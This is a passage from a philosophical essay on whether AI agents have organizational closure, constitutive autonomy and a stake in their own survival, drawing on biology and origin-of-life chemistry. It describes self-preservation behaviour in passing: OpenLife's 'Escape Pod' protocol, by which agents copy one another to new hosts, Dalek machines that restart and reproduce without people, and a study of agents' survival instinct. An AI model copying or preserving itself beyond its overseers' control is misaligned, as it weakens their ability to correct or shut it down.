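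The physical storage decays. The charge in an ordinary memory chip can leak away in less than a second, and disks fail after some years. But circuits in the hardware keep restoring the charge, and data-centre staff replace the disks. The host maintains the agent's files in the same way as any other files it stores.

Files can also become useless without changing. A tool for posting on a website stops working when the site changes its login page, and notes about people go out of date. Closure depends on whether a constraint keeps the aspects that let it affect a process. A broken tool has lost them, so repairing it counts as maintenance.

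Memory can also deteriorate by filling up. OpenLife's programs continually reweight and prune the memory graph. Masumori and colleagues compare this upkeep to how an organism actively maintains its structure.

The case for closure is thus stronger for the scaffold and memory than for the two scripts, whose fixed text cannot adapt. Researchers could test how much stronger by running two copies of an agent, preventing one from rewriting its files, and comparing them after several months. If the copy that could not rewrite its files worked just as well, the rewriting would contribute little to maintaining the agent.

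### Deleting one part at a time

López-Díaz and Gershenson propose a six-step procedure for testing a claim of closure:

1. State what the system is supposed to be doing, over what time scale and within what boundary.
2. Separate the constraints from the faster processes that they direct.
3. Draw a graph of which parts produce, maintain or modify which others, including everything that comes from outside.
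4. Disturb each constraint and check that the effect is specific, not just general damage.
5. Remove a constraint and see whether the system restores it, replaces it or works around it.
6. Repeat the analysis with other plausible boundaries, divisions into parts and time scales.

The claim is weaker if the system can do without the part, cannot regenerate it, or gets it from the experimenter or host. For the example agent, the fifth step would probably give these results:

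| Deleted part | What the rest of the agent can do | Outside help |
|---|---|---|
| One memory file | Write a new one from whatever its other files record | None, unless the lost facts were nowhere else |
| All of the memory | Start a new memory | A backup, to recover the old contents |
| One tool in the scaffold | Rewrite the tool if it knows what the tool should do | Perhaps a specification |
| The whole scaffold | Nothing, because no code is left to call the model | Somebody has to reinstall it |
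| The weights | Switch to another model if the scaffold allows it | Another company has to supply the model |
| The server | Move to another server if a copy of its files survives | Somebody has to supply the server |
| Power | Nothing until the power returns | A utility has to restore it |

In Dalek, the model rewrote a deleted controller from a specification, which is some evidence for the row about a single tool. OpenLife's agents have prepared for the loss of a server. Under their "Escape Pod" protocol, an encrypted copy of an agent can move to a new host once the other agents agree that its old host is dead.

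An agent that loses its whole scaffold cannot rebuild it, but neither could a cell replace its ribosomes if it lost them all, because ribosomes make the proteins that go into new ribosomes. A fairer test is to remove only some of them. A bacterium has thousands and can make more if it loses a few, whereas an agent usually has one working scaffold, and a single bad line of code may stop it. Spare copies would help, as would neighbours that restart a failed agent, as Dalek's machines can.

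The weights and server fail even the fairer test, because the agent may find a substitute for them but its own parts do not help to make one.

López-Díaz and Gershenson recommend reporting the results as a profile,

CEP = (e₁, e₂, …, eₙ),

where CEP stands for "closure evidence profile". Each eᵢ runs from 0 to 1 and measures the evidence that constraint i matters, that the system regenerates it, and that the surroundings do not keep supplying it. The example agent's memory and scaffold would get intermediate values, and its weights, hardware and power equipment would get values near zero.

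A single percentage for how much of the agent is in the loop could mislead, because it depends on how the constraints are counted. Two of the agent's six constraints are in the loop, which is a third. If the scaffold consists of twenty tools that each meet the conditions for closure, counting them separately puts 21 of the same agent's 25 constraints in the loop, or 84%.

### Does the energy rebuild the machine?

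On a stricter reading of closure, the constraints must direct a flow of matter and energy that rebuilds them. Montévil and Mossio contrast this with an inclined plane, which guides a ball as it rolls, though the rolling does nothing to produce or maintain the plane.

A computer chip is like the plane. It guides electric current through its circuits, but the current does not rebuild the chip. When an agent rewrites a file, the energy changes a stored pattern and leaves as heat, without making new transistors or wires. On the stricter reading, the scaffold and memory are not closed, because the loop leaves out the hardware that physically directs the energy.

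DNA is also a stored pattern, but a cell uses its energy to rebuild both the DNA and the enzymes and ribosomes that read it.

Rosen's version of closure is strict in another way, requiring every efficient cause in the system to come from inside it. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) takes this view and treats closure as all-or-nothing. It cites Louie, who extended Rosen's mathematics, for a proof that adding mechanical parts one by one can never achieve closure. It concludes that an AI system would not be alive even if it could anticipate events as organisms do, because outsiders would still have to build and maintain its predictive machinery.

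An agent that includes its weights is not closed by Rosen's standard. Montévil and Mossio's standard is more lenient because it allows a closed set to rely on constraints from outside. A small self-maintaining core that relies mostly on things outsiders make can therefore count as closed by their standard, but not by Rosen's.

### Food and catalysts

Research on the origin of life offers a test that explicitly accounts for what a system gets from outside. The test uses the idea of an autocatalytic set, which Kauffman introduced in 1971. This is a network of chemical reactions that sustains itself from simple ingredients, and in which each reaction is sped up by a molecule in the network.

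Hordijk (2023), in *A Concise and Formal Definition of RAF Sets and the RAF Algorithm*, gives the standard mathematical version. RAF stands for "reflexively autocatalytic and food-generated". The "food set" F contains the molecules that the environment provides. For a set of reactions R′, the closure cl(F) is the food together with everything that those reactions can make from it. This is a different use of "closure" from closure of constraints. R′ is a RAF set if every reaction in it meets two conditions:

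1. All of its ingredients are in cl(F).
2. At least one of its catalysts is in cl(F).

The set does not have to make all its own catalysts, because a catalyst can also be food.

An algorithm finds the largest RAF set in a network by starting with all the reactions, computing cl(F), and removing every reaction that lacks an ingredient or a catalyst in cl(F). It repeats these steps until no more reactions can be removed. In Hordijk's example with six reactions, r₆ is removed first because it has no catalyst. Since r₆ made the only catalyst for r₅, r₅ is removed next. The remaining four reactions form a RAF set.

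Two of those four reactions make each other's catalysts, so one has to happen without a catalyst, which it can do slowly, before the other can speed up. The example agent's scaffold and memory similarly help to write each other, but no scaffold appears spontaneously, so a person has to write the first one.

The algorithm can also test the agent if we treat rewriting the memory, rewriting the scaffold, training the weights and making the hardware as four reactions, with electricity, raw materials and outside text as the food. Rewriting the memory needs the scaffold, weights and hardware as catalysts, and rewriting the scaffold needs the memory, weights and hardware. Hordijk requires only one catalyst per reaction, but *Minimality in Reflexive and Stoichiometric Autocatalysis* (2026) uses a version in which several can act together.

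Companies and factories train the weights and make the hardware, so nothing in this network catalyses those two reactions, and the algorithm removes them. The two rewriting reactions then lack some of their catalysts, so the algorithm removes them too, leaving no reactions in the network.

If the food set includes the weights and hardware, the two rewriting reactions survive and form a RAF set, even though the agent itself has not changed.

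Chemists have a convention that food should be simple. In *Can a self-sustaining chemical network emerge due to just a few catalysts?* (Kim and Sönmez, 2026), molecules are strings of letters, and the food consists of all strings up to a fixed short length. A trained language model is very complicated, so calling it food departs from this convention.

Kim and Sönmez also show how much one powerful catalyst can do. In their model, molecule x catalyses reaction r with probability

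1 − exp(−λ Wₓ K(x, r)),

where λ is the overall level of catalysis, Wₓ is the activity of the molecule, and K(x, r) is how well it suits the reaction. Wₓ varies at random between molecules. If a few molecules are active enough, the probability that a RAF set exists can approach 1 as the maximum string length grows, even while λ falls towards 0. In some cases a single molecule is enough.

A language model is rather like such a molecule because it can help with almost any rewriting task. We should therefore expect a loop to form around a model that comes from outside the agent, so the loop is weak evidence that the agent maintains itself.

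Analysts also have some freedom in deciding what catalyses what. *Minimality in Reflexive and Stoichiometric Autocatalysis* proves that any set of reactions that can run from the food becomes a RAF set under a suitable choice of catalysts. In chemistry, experiments determine which molecules are catalysts. A claim that an agent's notes shape its scaffold needs similar evidence, such as whether the agent edits the scaffold differently after the notes are deleted.

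*Autocatalytic Constraint Closure as an Organizational Principle for Machine Consciousness* (Vieira and Gabora, 2026) applies RAF sets to AI, with stimuli and internal representations as the catalysts. These prompt mental operations that produce new representations. The paper finds that AI systems have limited autocatalytic organization within a task but no closure that persists across contexts. It suggests that a RAF set may form briefly during in-context learning, when a model picks up a pattern from its prompt without changing its weights.

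Persistent memory might make such a network of representations last longer. A lasting network would be evidence of an integrated view of the world, but it would not show that the agent maintains the machinery it runs on.

### Is the boundary found or chosen?

Rider argues that critics such as Garson misunderstand what closure of constraints is for. Rider sees it as a tool for building models, to be judged by how well it guides research, not by whether someone can find an odd case that fits it. Rider relies on the biologist Richard Levins's argument that no model can maximise generality, realism and precision at once. Closure is very general, so researchers have to fill in the details for each system they study.

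They also have to decide what counts as a constraint. A red blood cell is a stable constraint in a study of the chemistry inside it, but part of the flow in a study of circulation. Rider's examples of successful use include a model of breast tissue growing in a three-dimensional culture, where researchers can add or remove constraints to find out what each contributes.

If Rider is right, the two scripts are a harmless curiosity. It matters more whether closure helps anyone understand agents. We can already predict from an ordinary engineering diagram that an agent will stop when its server does. Closure adds the prediction that parts will deteriorate when other parts stop maintaining them, which the frozen-copy experiment would test.

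But if closure is only a modelling tool, fitting a model of closure to an agent does not settle whether the agent is autonomous. Rider accepts that the people who developed the theory want to describe the real causal structure of living things, so they may not welcome this defence.

The blog post *Minimal Autopoiesis in an AI System* illustrates how the answer can depend on where the system's boundary is drawn. The author's computer does not order its own replacement parts, but it sometimes gets them installed by acting on its owner, so a boundary that includes the owner also includes the repairer. The post suggests that one could instead treat the computer's electrical configuration as the system and the hardware as its environment, which places the parts that need repair outside the system.

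Montévil and Mossio's definition excludes the owner from the agent's boundary unless the owner's maintenance also depends on the computer. It still allows the hardware to be treated as part of the environment.

The boundary is only partly a matter of choice. Whoever lists the parts and time scales chooses how finely to divide the system. Experiments can then show which of those parts depend on which, and the closed set follows from the definition.

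That choice is awkward for the example agent because its scaffold and memory are both text files, and a file of standing instructions could belong to either. If the scaffold and memory count as one part, the agent has a single constraint that helps to maintain itself, as a candle flame does, and it no longer has closure.

The loops in a cell depend much less on how we divide it into parts. Montévil and Mossio point out that many of a cell's constraints depend on the membrane and the ribosomes, so its network contains many overlapping loops, and plenty would remain if we merged two parts. The agent has only one loop, which disappears if we treat two kinds of file as the same part.

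## Does reliance on people, power and hardware rule out constitutive autonomy?

Even if an agent's memory and scaffold maintain each other, people still train its model, make its chips and supply its electricity. Some philosophers and biologists take this dependence to show that AI systems lack constitutive autonomy. Others reply that organisms also depend on things they did not make. Whether that reply succeeds depends on what organisms get from outside and what they do with it.

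### Two versions of the argument

Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, apply the three conditions from *Defining Agency* to ChatGPT and similar systems. They conclude that these systems fail the first condition, individuality:

1. An autonomous agent must produce itself, or at least sustain itself, and so distinguish itself from an environment that it helps to define.
2. A language model relies on human intervention and tools for its existence and maintenance, and it operates in a predetermined environment.
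3. A language model is therefore not an individual of the required kind, and so it is not an autonomous agent.

Barandiaran and Almendros also find it hard to tell whether the individual would be the text passing through the network, the network itself or the underlying hardware, which works the same way whatever it computes. They separately object that a model does not generate its own norms.

They mainly assess chatbots. They compare a language model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and relies on notes to himself. The agents they discuss are mostly early ones from 2023, such as AutoGPT, which gave a model extra memory, planning, self-evaluation, tools or other agents. They accept that these additions make a model more of a source of its own behaviour, but not that the additions make it an individual.

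One of Barandiaran and Almendros's reasons, that a language model is not even directly affected by its own activity, fits newer agents less well. It still holds for the weights in most agents, but what an OpenLife agent does one day changes the files that guide it the next. Barandiaran and Almendros also accept that a self-sustaining network of habits can make something an individual, so agents with lasting memories might qualify. But people and tools still keep those agents going, so the second premise holds for them too.

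Rubin, Roli and colleagues (2026), in *Genealogies of organizational closure*, consider agents with tools and persistent memory, and accept that these have some circularity. They argue as follows:

1. A constitutively autonomous system has organizational closure, which means that its efficient causes produce and regenerate one another.
2. In an AI agent, what goes round the loop is information, policy updates and changes of state.
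3. These loops "do not regenerate the constraints that make those loops possible". The agent's objectives, training, evaluation criteria, computing infrastructure and energy come from outside.
4. Such agents are therefore "engineered approximations of closure", and they lack constitutive autonomy.

Rubin and colleagues also hold that no algorithm can fully capture closure, but this argument does not need that claim.

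Their third premise relies on the distinction between feedback and closure, which *The Triadic Principle of Biology* also draws. A coding agent that runs a test, reads the result and tries again has feedback but not closure, because the result does not help build or repair the model, the test or the computer.

Barandiaran and Almendros object that a language model needs outside help, while Rubin and colleagues object, more precisely, that an agent does not regenerate its own constraints. Rubin and colleagues say explicitly that a closed system remains open to matter and energy, so energy does not belong on their list of troubling dependencies. The other items on the list direct what the agent does, as constraints do.

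### A robot that orders its own legs

In August 2025 the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel described an imaginary robot to show that ordinary engineering could produce an autopoietic machine. He was replying to the neuroscientist Anil Seth and others who argue that AI systems are not conscious because they are not autopoietic.

The robot in *Minimal Autopoiesis in an AI System* runs on solar power and moves towards light when its charge is low. Electromagnets hold its modules together, so it falls apart if the power fails. When it detects a fault in its left leg, it orders a replacement, checks that the part is compatible, releases the old one and installs the new one. It has three processors, so two can keep it running while it replaces the third. It also looks for cracks in its plastic shell and replaces damaged sections.

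Schwitzgebel calls this robot "minimally autopoietic". It depends on shipments, but people also depend on nutrients their bodies cannot make, such as vitamins and some amino acids, and sometimes order them online. If installing a finished leg does not count as making one, the leg could arrive in three pieces for the robot to assemble.

*Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) sets a standard that would exclude the robot. It requires an autopoietic system to make its components from raw matter, so a machine with prefabricated parts and a control loop that somebody else designed does not qualify. The paper starts from Biological Idealism, a metaphysical view on which each conscious subject is a localized part of a fundamental field, but readers can assess the standard without accepting that view.

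*From Maps to Metabolism* similarly distinguishes "weak" from "strong" embodiment. A machine is only weakly embodied if an engineer produced and organized its parts, and strongly embodied if its own activity produces and sustains them. Using biological materials would not be enough for strong embodiment, because an engineer could assemble those too.

Montévil and Mossio's definition of dependence gives a more detailed answer. A leg can do its job only if it has a suitable shape and mechanism and is firmly attached to the body. The factory produces the shape and mechanism, but the robot's arm constrains the process that attaches the leg. The installed leg therefore depends on the arm for its attachment, one of the aspects it needs to do its job. If the robot has two arms that can each replace the other, the arms form a closed pair.

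So the robot does contribute to its own parts, but only a little, since the factory supplies nearly everything that makes an arm useful. The comparison with amino acids is therefore weak. Amino acids are materials that cannot digest lactose until a cell builds them into an enzyme, but a new processor is already a working constraint, because it can compute before the robot installs it.

Joining three pieces of a leg hardly changes this. If the robot instead received shipments of metal and silicon and made its own legs and processors from them, it would be much more like an organism.

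Vitamins support Schwitzgebel's argument better. Human cells cannot make biotin, a B vitamin, but they attach it to certain enzymes that cannot work without it and do not use it up. Biotin is therefore almost ready to serve as part of a constraint when it enters the body, and people take it in all their lives.

### What organisms get from outside

Schwitzgebel's reply is an instance of Hintze's more general point that no organism builds itself without outside help. All organisms need building blocks, energy, space and a suitable physical environment, and viruses also need a host to provide their entire metabolism.

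The table compares several biological cases with an agent that rents its server and model.

| Case | Materials and energy from outside | Constraints from outside | What the system makes itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person who needs essential amino acids | Nine amino acids | None in this case | The enzymes and other proteins built from them |
| Person with gut bacteria | Nutrients that the bacteria release from fibre | Bacterial enzymes that digest the fibre; some vitamins | Nearly all of the body's own enzymes, cells and organs |
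| *Chlamydia*, a bacterium that grows only inside other cells | Nutrients and some ATP | The host cell that shelters it | Its own ribosomes, enzymes and membrane |
| Virus | All its building blocks and energy | The host's ribosomes and much else | Its genes and, in many viruses, an enzyme that copies them |
| Patient on a ventilator | Food and oxygen | The ventilator | Nearly everything in the body |
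| Rented AI agent | Electricity and new text | Weights, runtime and hardware | Its memory and later versions of its scaffold |

The virus is the closest match to the agent. Many viruses have genes for an enzyme that copies those genes, so the genes and the enzyme depend on each other, much as the agent's scaffold and memory do. But the host's ribosomes build the enzyme, and the virus does nothing to make or repair them.

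Hintze uses the virus to show that something can depend heavily on its surroundings and still evolve by natural selection. But evolution does not require closure, so the example does not show that a virus is constitutively autonomous.

Whether something can survive alone is a poor guide to how much of itself it produces. Like a virus, *Chlamydia* cannot reproduce without a host, but unlike a virus, it takes in nutrients and builds its own ribosomes, which make its proteins.

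A patient on a ventilator is a problem for Barandiaran and Almendros's argument. The patient would die without human intervention and tools, so something close to their second premise is true of the patient, who is still an individual. They use a hospital patient to make a different point, that a nurse's care may serve the patient's needs but is not something the patient does. By the same reasoning, the ventilator's pumping is not the patient's action. The patient's cells, however, still make enzymes and repair membranes.

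Barandiaran and Almendros could reply that they ask only whether a system produces or sustains itself, not whether it does so without help. The patient's body does this with help, while a chatbot does not do it at all. This is a better argument, but it depends on what the system contributes to its own production or maintenance, so pointing out that people and tools maintain it is not enough to rule out constitutive autonomy.

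### Borrowed parts

*The Interactive Construction of Biological Individuality Through Biotic Entrenchment* describes several organisms that import complete working parts. For example, the sea slug *Elysia chlorotica* eats algae and keeps their chloroplasts, the structures that carry out photosynthesis, in its gut cells. It can then live for months mainly on light.

Chloroplasts wear out, and they need proteins that their own genes do not code for. In the algae, the cell nucleus supplied many of these. The evidence suggests that the slug now helps to maintain chloroplasts it did not make by supplying them with some of the missing proteins, which it makes using genes that its ancestors acquired from algae.

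The slug example shows that it matters what a system does with a part after acquiring it. An agent that calls a company's model over the internet does nothing to maintain that model. An agent that downloaded an open-weight model and kept retraining it, as SEAL does on a small scale, would be more like the slug.

In other cases, the organism depends on a part that it does not make, contain or repair. The ocean bacterium *Prochlorococcus* has lost the genes for enzymes that break down hydrogen peroxide, which can kill a pure culture within hours. It survives because other microbes use their own enzymes to remove the peroxide from the water.

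These examples count against any definition of closure that requires an organism to make all its own catalysts. The paper favours a more relaxed view, in which a system maintains itself if the parts it produces can bring in the rest and keep them together as a physical unit. Schwitzgebel's robot would easily meet this condition. The rented agent would have more difficulty, because paying for a distant server does not physically unite the server with the agent. But the relaxed view drops the distinction between making a part and ordering one, which is the point in dispute.

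### Which version survives?

The argument from dependence needs a rule that excludes current agents without also excluding ordinary organisms. The table shows four candidates.

| What would rule out constitutive autonomy | Living things it would exclude | Does it exclude the rented agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Needing anything from outside | All of them | Yes |
| Needing any constraint from outside | *Prochlorococcus*, patients on ventilators, anyone who needs biotin | Yes |
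| Making none of one's own constraints | None | No, because the agent rewrites its scaffold and memory |
| Getting from outside most of what directs the production of one's parts | Viruses, if they count as living | Yes |

The first two rules are too strong. The third rule is too weak, and it also reveals a problem with the third premise of Rubin and colleagues. Taken literally, that premise is false of an agent that edits its own scaffold, because the scaffold is one of the constraints that make the agent's loop possible. Dalek's model, for example, wrote a new controller after the old one was gone. The premise is still true of the weights, the hardware and most of the runtime.

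The fourth rule still holds, because it depends on which processes the outside constraint directs. A ventilator moves air, and the patient's cells use the oxygen. Like a membrane channel that admits sugar, the ventilator supplies a process without shaping the patient's enzymes. A language model's weights, by contrast, help determine every line of the files the agent writes.

The rule cannot be absolute, because biotin takes part in making the fats that go into membranes. But biotin only carries a small chemical group, while the enzyme it is attached to, which the cell made, determines which reaction takes place. By contrast, a short note may prompt the agent to rewrite a tool, but the model supplies most of the knowledge of how to do it.

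Researchers could partly settle how far the proportions are reversed by giving the same files to different models, and different files to the same model, then comparing the resulting scaffolds. In Szeider's experiments, what the agents chose to do depended heavily on the model, but Grok 4's rating of its own experience depended heavily on the history it inherited.

With the fourth rule, the argument becomes:

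1. A constitutively autonomous system produces and maintains most of what directs the production of its parts.
2. In current agents, the weights, runtime and hardware do most of this directing.
3. Current agents do not produce or maintain the weights or hardware, and they do little for the runtime.
4. Current agents are therefore not constitutively autonomous.

Neither electricity nor people appear in these premises. Electricity is absent because it is a source of energy. People matter only because they currently make and repair the weights, runtime and hardware, and the argument would still hold if another machine did this for the agent. The argument applies only to current agents, because an agent that came to produce its own weights and hardware would make the third premise false.

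The weak point is the word "most" in the first premise. Biologists have no agreed way to measure how much each constraint contributes, and a critic could ask why "most" should be the threshold. Today the agent falls so far short that the exact threshold makes little difference.

Dalek is a useful test because Xie designed it to need less outside help. The machine itself can install a part, restart and reproduce, and the design does not assume that a person is present. Dalek therefore depends much less on people for software upkeep.

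Dalek still fails the fourth rule, even with the host's contributions declared. Its new parts come from a remote model whose weights it cannot influence, and they run on hardware that the host supplies.

### When can a system tolerate an outside constraint?

Closure theorists have faced this problem in biology. Bich (2019), in *The problem of functional boundaries in prebiotic and inter-biological systems*, says that critics often confuse closure with self-sufficiency. Closure determines "a subset of its own conditions of existence, not all of them".

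In Bich's simplest example, from the origin of life, catalyst A helps make catalyst B, and B helps make A. They cannot build a membrane, so in open water they would drift apart and stop reacting. Inside a tiny pore in a rock, they stay close enough to keep reacting. They do nothing to produce the pore, so it is not part of the closed system. Bich still credits A and B with a basic form of closure, though outside conditions determine more of what happens to them than of what happens to a modern cell.

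A system like this might have closure without full autonomy. The same could reasonably be said of the agent's scaffold and memory, but the agent's case is weaker because the model does much of the work of making them, whereas the pore keeps A and B in place while they make each other.

Relations between organisms are more complicated, because the outside constraint may belong to another closed system. Bich sees no difficulty for closure when two organisms exchange nutrients, because each supplies materials to the other. Gut bacteria mostly help people in this way. For Bich, the harder cases involve control, where one organism's parts direct processes inside another. For example, bacteria in a biofilm, a dense colony on a surface, can pass each other enzymes as well as food. The parasite *Cymothoa exigua* destroys a fish's tongue, attaches itself to the stub and serves as the new tongue.

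Bich holds that organisms can take part in such arrangements without losing their own closure. A fish whose tongue has been replaced by a parasite still makes nearly all of its other parts. The parasite is an outside constraint that extends the fish's existing network.

Montévil and Mossio count the dependences inside a volume V, and this count, K(V), can show whether there is such a network. They imagine two cells, each of which directly performs a function that the other needs. Strictly speaking, only the pair is closed. But as V expands through the pair, the number of dependences gained at spatial scale l, written δK(V, l), rises inside the first cell, drops sharply at its edge and rises again inside the second. The functions that the cells share show up separately, at a larger scale. Each cell thus has a strong "tendency to closure" of its own, even though it needs the other.

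A cell in an animal's body is a different case. The body needs tissues made of many cells, but gaining or losing one cell makes a negligible difference. A single cell therefore does not usually count as a constraint on the body, and Montévil and Mossio treat the cell's closure as nested inside the body's rather than merged with it.

An agent's relation to the company that runs its model is more one-sided than any of these. One customer's payments make almost no difference to the company, and they count as fuel in any case. The company's servers are therefore part of the agent's environment, as the pore is for the two catalysts. That alone would not rule out constitutive autonomy. But without the servers, the agent's side contains only the two dependences between the scaffold and the memory, which are too few to form a dense network.

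An agent could therefore use an outside model and still be autonomous, but only if it already produced most of its other working parts. A person who relies on a ventilator meets this condition, but a virus that relies on its host's ribosomes does not.

### Does autonomy come in degrees?

The surviving argument depends on how much of itself a system produces, which suggests that constitutive autonomy is a matter of degree. Masumori and colleagues describe a common view in artificial life that a system is more autonomous the more its activity contributes to its own persistence.

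López-Díaz and Gershenson propose a more structured version. They divide what people call agency into four conditions:

- **Autonomy** is the regeneration, from inside, of the constraints that make up the system, while materials pass in and out.
- **Goal-directedness** is the maintenance of the system in a state where it can survive.
- **Agency** is the system's use of anticipation to adjust how it interacts with its surroundings.
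- **Open-endedness** is the ability to change what counts as surviving, along with the means of sensing and acting.

López-Díaz and Gershenson arrange systems in a partial order according to which organizational relations each one has. A system ranks higher than another if it has all of the other's relations and some extra ones. If each has a relation that the other lacks, neither ranks higher. They also warn that the order is not a ladder that systems climb during evolution.

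The same idea works for agents if we compare which constraints they regenerate. An agent that rewrites its files and retrains its own weights ranks above one that only rewrites its files. But an agent that retrains its weights on a rented server ranks neither above nor below one that repairs its own server but rents its model. A single autonomy score would hide which constraints each agent regenerates.

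A closure theorist who follows Montévil and Mossio can accept much of this. A set of constraints is either closed or not, but a closed set can be large or small. Montévil and Mossio say that the tendency to closure comes in degrees. They expect it to be stronger in a free-living cell with a nucleus than in a cell of an animal's body, and stronger in a single bacterium than in a biofilm.

Someone who holds that constitutive autonomy comes in degrees need not accept that every kind of self-reliance increases it. Longer unattended operation, a cheaper model or a bigger budget need not enlarge an agent's closed set. And regulating itself well does not give a system with no closed set, such as a thermostat, even a small amount of constitutive autonomy.

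Rosen's followers concede less. Rubin and colleagues invite research into how artificial systems might approach closure, but they distinguish approaching it from having it. On their view, an agent that produced its own weights and software but not its hardware would come closer to closure but still lack constitutive autonomy.

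## Is anything at stake for an agent that can be stopped and restarted?

An agent that stops running leaves its files on a disk, and somebody can start it again a year later, whereas a cell that stops maintaining its parts soon falls apart and nobody can put it back together. Many theorists of closure think this difference matters, because they hold that things can be good or bad for a system only if it is in danger of ceasing to exist.

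### From danger to norms

The idea goes back to the philosopher Hans Jonas. An organism keeps its form while continually replacing its matter, so it does not depend on any particular atoms, but it can never stop taking in new ones. Jonas called this "needful freedom". The enactive approach traces the mind to an organism's activity to keep itself alive. *Irruption Theory* explains that this approach adopted the notions of needful freedom and precariousness from Jonas.

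The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo later made precariousness a requirement for autonomy. A closed network is precarious if each of its processes would tend to run down without the others, even if physical conditions were otherwise the same. Without this requirement, closure would be too easy to achieve. For example, a pattern of activity in a simulated neural network can sustain itself, but the rules that update the network would still run without the pattern.

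The argument from precariousness to norms has four steps:

1. An organism exists only while its processes keep one another going.
2. These processes would run down if the organism did nothing.
3. What the organism encounters can therefore help it continue or hasten its end.
4. So some things are good for the organism and others are bad for it, whatever anyone else thinks of them.

Sugar, for instance, is neither good nor bad until there is a bacterium that needs it.

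Di Paolo noticed a gap in this argument. Autopoiesis is all or nothing, so a starving bacterium with an hour to live still counts as producing itself, and the definition does not imply that it will do anything about its hunger. In 2005 Di Paolo proposed a further condition, adaptivity. An adaptive system can tell whether a change brings it closer to the limits of its survival or takes it further away, and it can change course before it reaches them. A bacterium does this when it swims towards sugar, whereas a candle flame never burns more slowly to save wax. *Pregnant Agencies* distinguishes the living from the non-living in the same way: everything far from equilibrium tends to decay, but only living systems actively counteract this.

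A sceptic can accept the first three steps and reject the fourth. Poison shortens a bacterium's life, but calling the poison bad seems to add a judgement to that fact about cause and effect. Defenders reply that the bacterium itself makes the distinction by treating sugar and poison differently.

However, a cell's actions do not always help it survive. *Matters of life and death in computational cell biology* (McShaffrey, Agmon and Beer, 2026) describes several dedicated pathways by which cells kill themselves, often in ways that take account of the surrounding cells. If a cell can succeed or fail at dying, some of its norms must come from the body it belongs to.

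### What happens during a pause

Even if the argument works for organisms, it applies to AI agents only if they are precarious too. Beer and Di Paolo (2023), in *The theoretical foundations of enaction*, distinguish systemic, processual and thermodynamic fragility. Roughly, these mean that a whole can break up, its processes can run down, and its material can decay without a supply of energy. For each, they ask which aspects of the system are hardwired and which emerge and need continual upkeep.

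Their example is the glider in the Game of Life, a grid whose cells switch on or off at each step depending on how many of their neighbours are on. A glider is a small pattern that keeps re-forming as it travels across the grid. A collision can destroy it, but the grid and the rules are hardwired and cannot wear out.

The host keeps an agent's files intact whether or not the agent is running, so the files are more like the grid in Conway's Game of Life than a glider moving across it. OpenLife's agents stop many times a day. Background programs may tidy an agent's memory between sessions, but the agent does nothing until its timer starts it again. Backups lower the stakes further, because if somebody deletes an agent and restores the previous night's copy, the agent loses only a day of notes.

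Organisms can pause too. A clinic can freeze an embryo and thaw it years later. Some cells form spores, and McShaffrey and colleagues point out that metabolism almost stops in them. So an agent's ability to pause does not by itself show that nothing is at stake for it.

Freezing an embryo stops its maintenance, but also stops nearly all the chemistry that would damage it. If the embryo's metabolism stopped at body temperature, it would soon die. An agent's maintenance can stop while everything around it carries on as before, and its files will still be intact. Di Paolo's definition compares otherwise equivalent physical situations, so by that definition the embryo is precarious and the agent's files are not. The glider is like the embryo in this respect. If somebody saves the whole grid, switches off the computer and resumes a week later, the glider will be as fragile as before.

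Spores are a harder case because they can survive for a long time without being frozen, but a dormant cell can still die. McShaffrey and colleagues cite evidence that dormant yeast dies when it loses the ability to express its genes and so make new proteins. A long pause can leave an agent's tools and notes out of date, but it does not damage the agent's ability to rewrite them.

Another reply is that a running session, unlike the files, does end, and anything the agent has not written down is lost with it. This is not enough for the argument from precariousness, which requires a process that helps to keep itself going. A song also ends when somebody closes the music player, but it does nothing to keep itself playing.

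The series of sessions is a better candidate for having something at stake than any single session. OpenLife agents leave notes in each session for the next, and they can set the interval at which they wake, so what an agent does in one session influences when the next one starts. But until the money runs out, the timer will wake the agent however badly the last session went.

### Does a budget create a norm?

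Masumori and colleagues intended OpenLife's budget rule, under which running out of money counted as death, to make persistence matter to the agents. A distinction from Beer, McShaffrey and Gaul's *Deriving The Intrinsic Viability Constraint of an Emergent Individual from First Principles* can help assess this. They separate intrinsic limits on survival, which arise from the system's own closed organization, from extrinsic limits, which somebody imposes from outside. Biologists often impose extrinsic limits in computer models, for instance by declaring a simulated cell dead when the level of some chemical falls too low.

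OpenLife's rule is extrinsic. By introducing a daily allowance, the researchers could turn death into an overnight pause without altering how the agents worked.

An OpenLife agent that runs out of money is only partly like a bacterium without food. A defender might point out that model calls cost real money, whatever the researchers call an empty account, and that the model won't run if nobody pays, much as the bacterium stops moving. But the starved bacterium's parts break down, while the agent's files stay as they are until somebody pays. A bacterium also dies if it does nothing, whereas the agent spends money only when it acts, so it could keep its balance indefinitely by making no model calls.

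The comparison with an organism would be closer if an agent rented its own server, had no backup and lost its files when it failed to pay, because it would then have to earn money to keep existing. But how long the agent could go without paying would still depend on the hosting company's policy, and the company could extend that time by keeping unpaid accounts for another month. An organism's surroundings also affect how long it can last without food, but they act on parts that are already breaking down.

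### Do language models have norms of their own?

Barandiaran and Almendros argue that an agent must be at risk of degrading unless it acts, and must be sensitive to that risk. They give several reasons why ChatGPT doesn't meet this condition, some of which apply less well to newer agents.

| Reason | Does it apply to newer agents? |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT is not precarious | Yes, because their files survive inactivity |
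| It does not set its own goals | Partly; some choose projects, but the model and prompt strongly influence the choice |
| Training fits it to an external measure of error | Yes, for the weights |
| It does not notice its mistakes unless someone asks | Much less, because many agents test and correct their own work |

The last reason has held up least well over time. Dalek's model, for example, corrected a tool that had failed its tests. But a person had set the task, so the agent was detecting failure by that person's standard.

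An externally set measure of error, called a loss function, is a weaker reason than it first appears to deny that an agent has norms of its own. A bacterium did not choose its attraction to sugar, which natural selection shaped. A trait that originated outside a system can still serve that system's own norms if it now helps to maintain the system. The case against newer agents therefore depends mainly on their lack of precariousness.

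Barandiaran and Almendros think a self-sustaining network of habits can generate norms too. Someone who identifies as a philosopher, for instance, wants to write a good paper even though their survival doesn't depend on it.

Because OpenLife prunes its agents' memory, a habit stored there could fade unless the agent kept using it, much as a person's habit can. But the agent would keep the habit if somebody switched the pruning off, whereas in people the plasticity that lets habits fade also lets them form.

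### A world with too little food

Some agents act as if their survival mattered. Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, placed eight language models in a world based on Sugarscape, a classic simulation in which agents compete for food on a grid.

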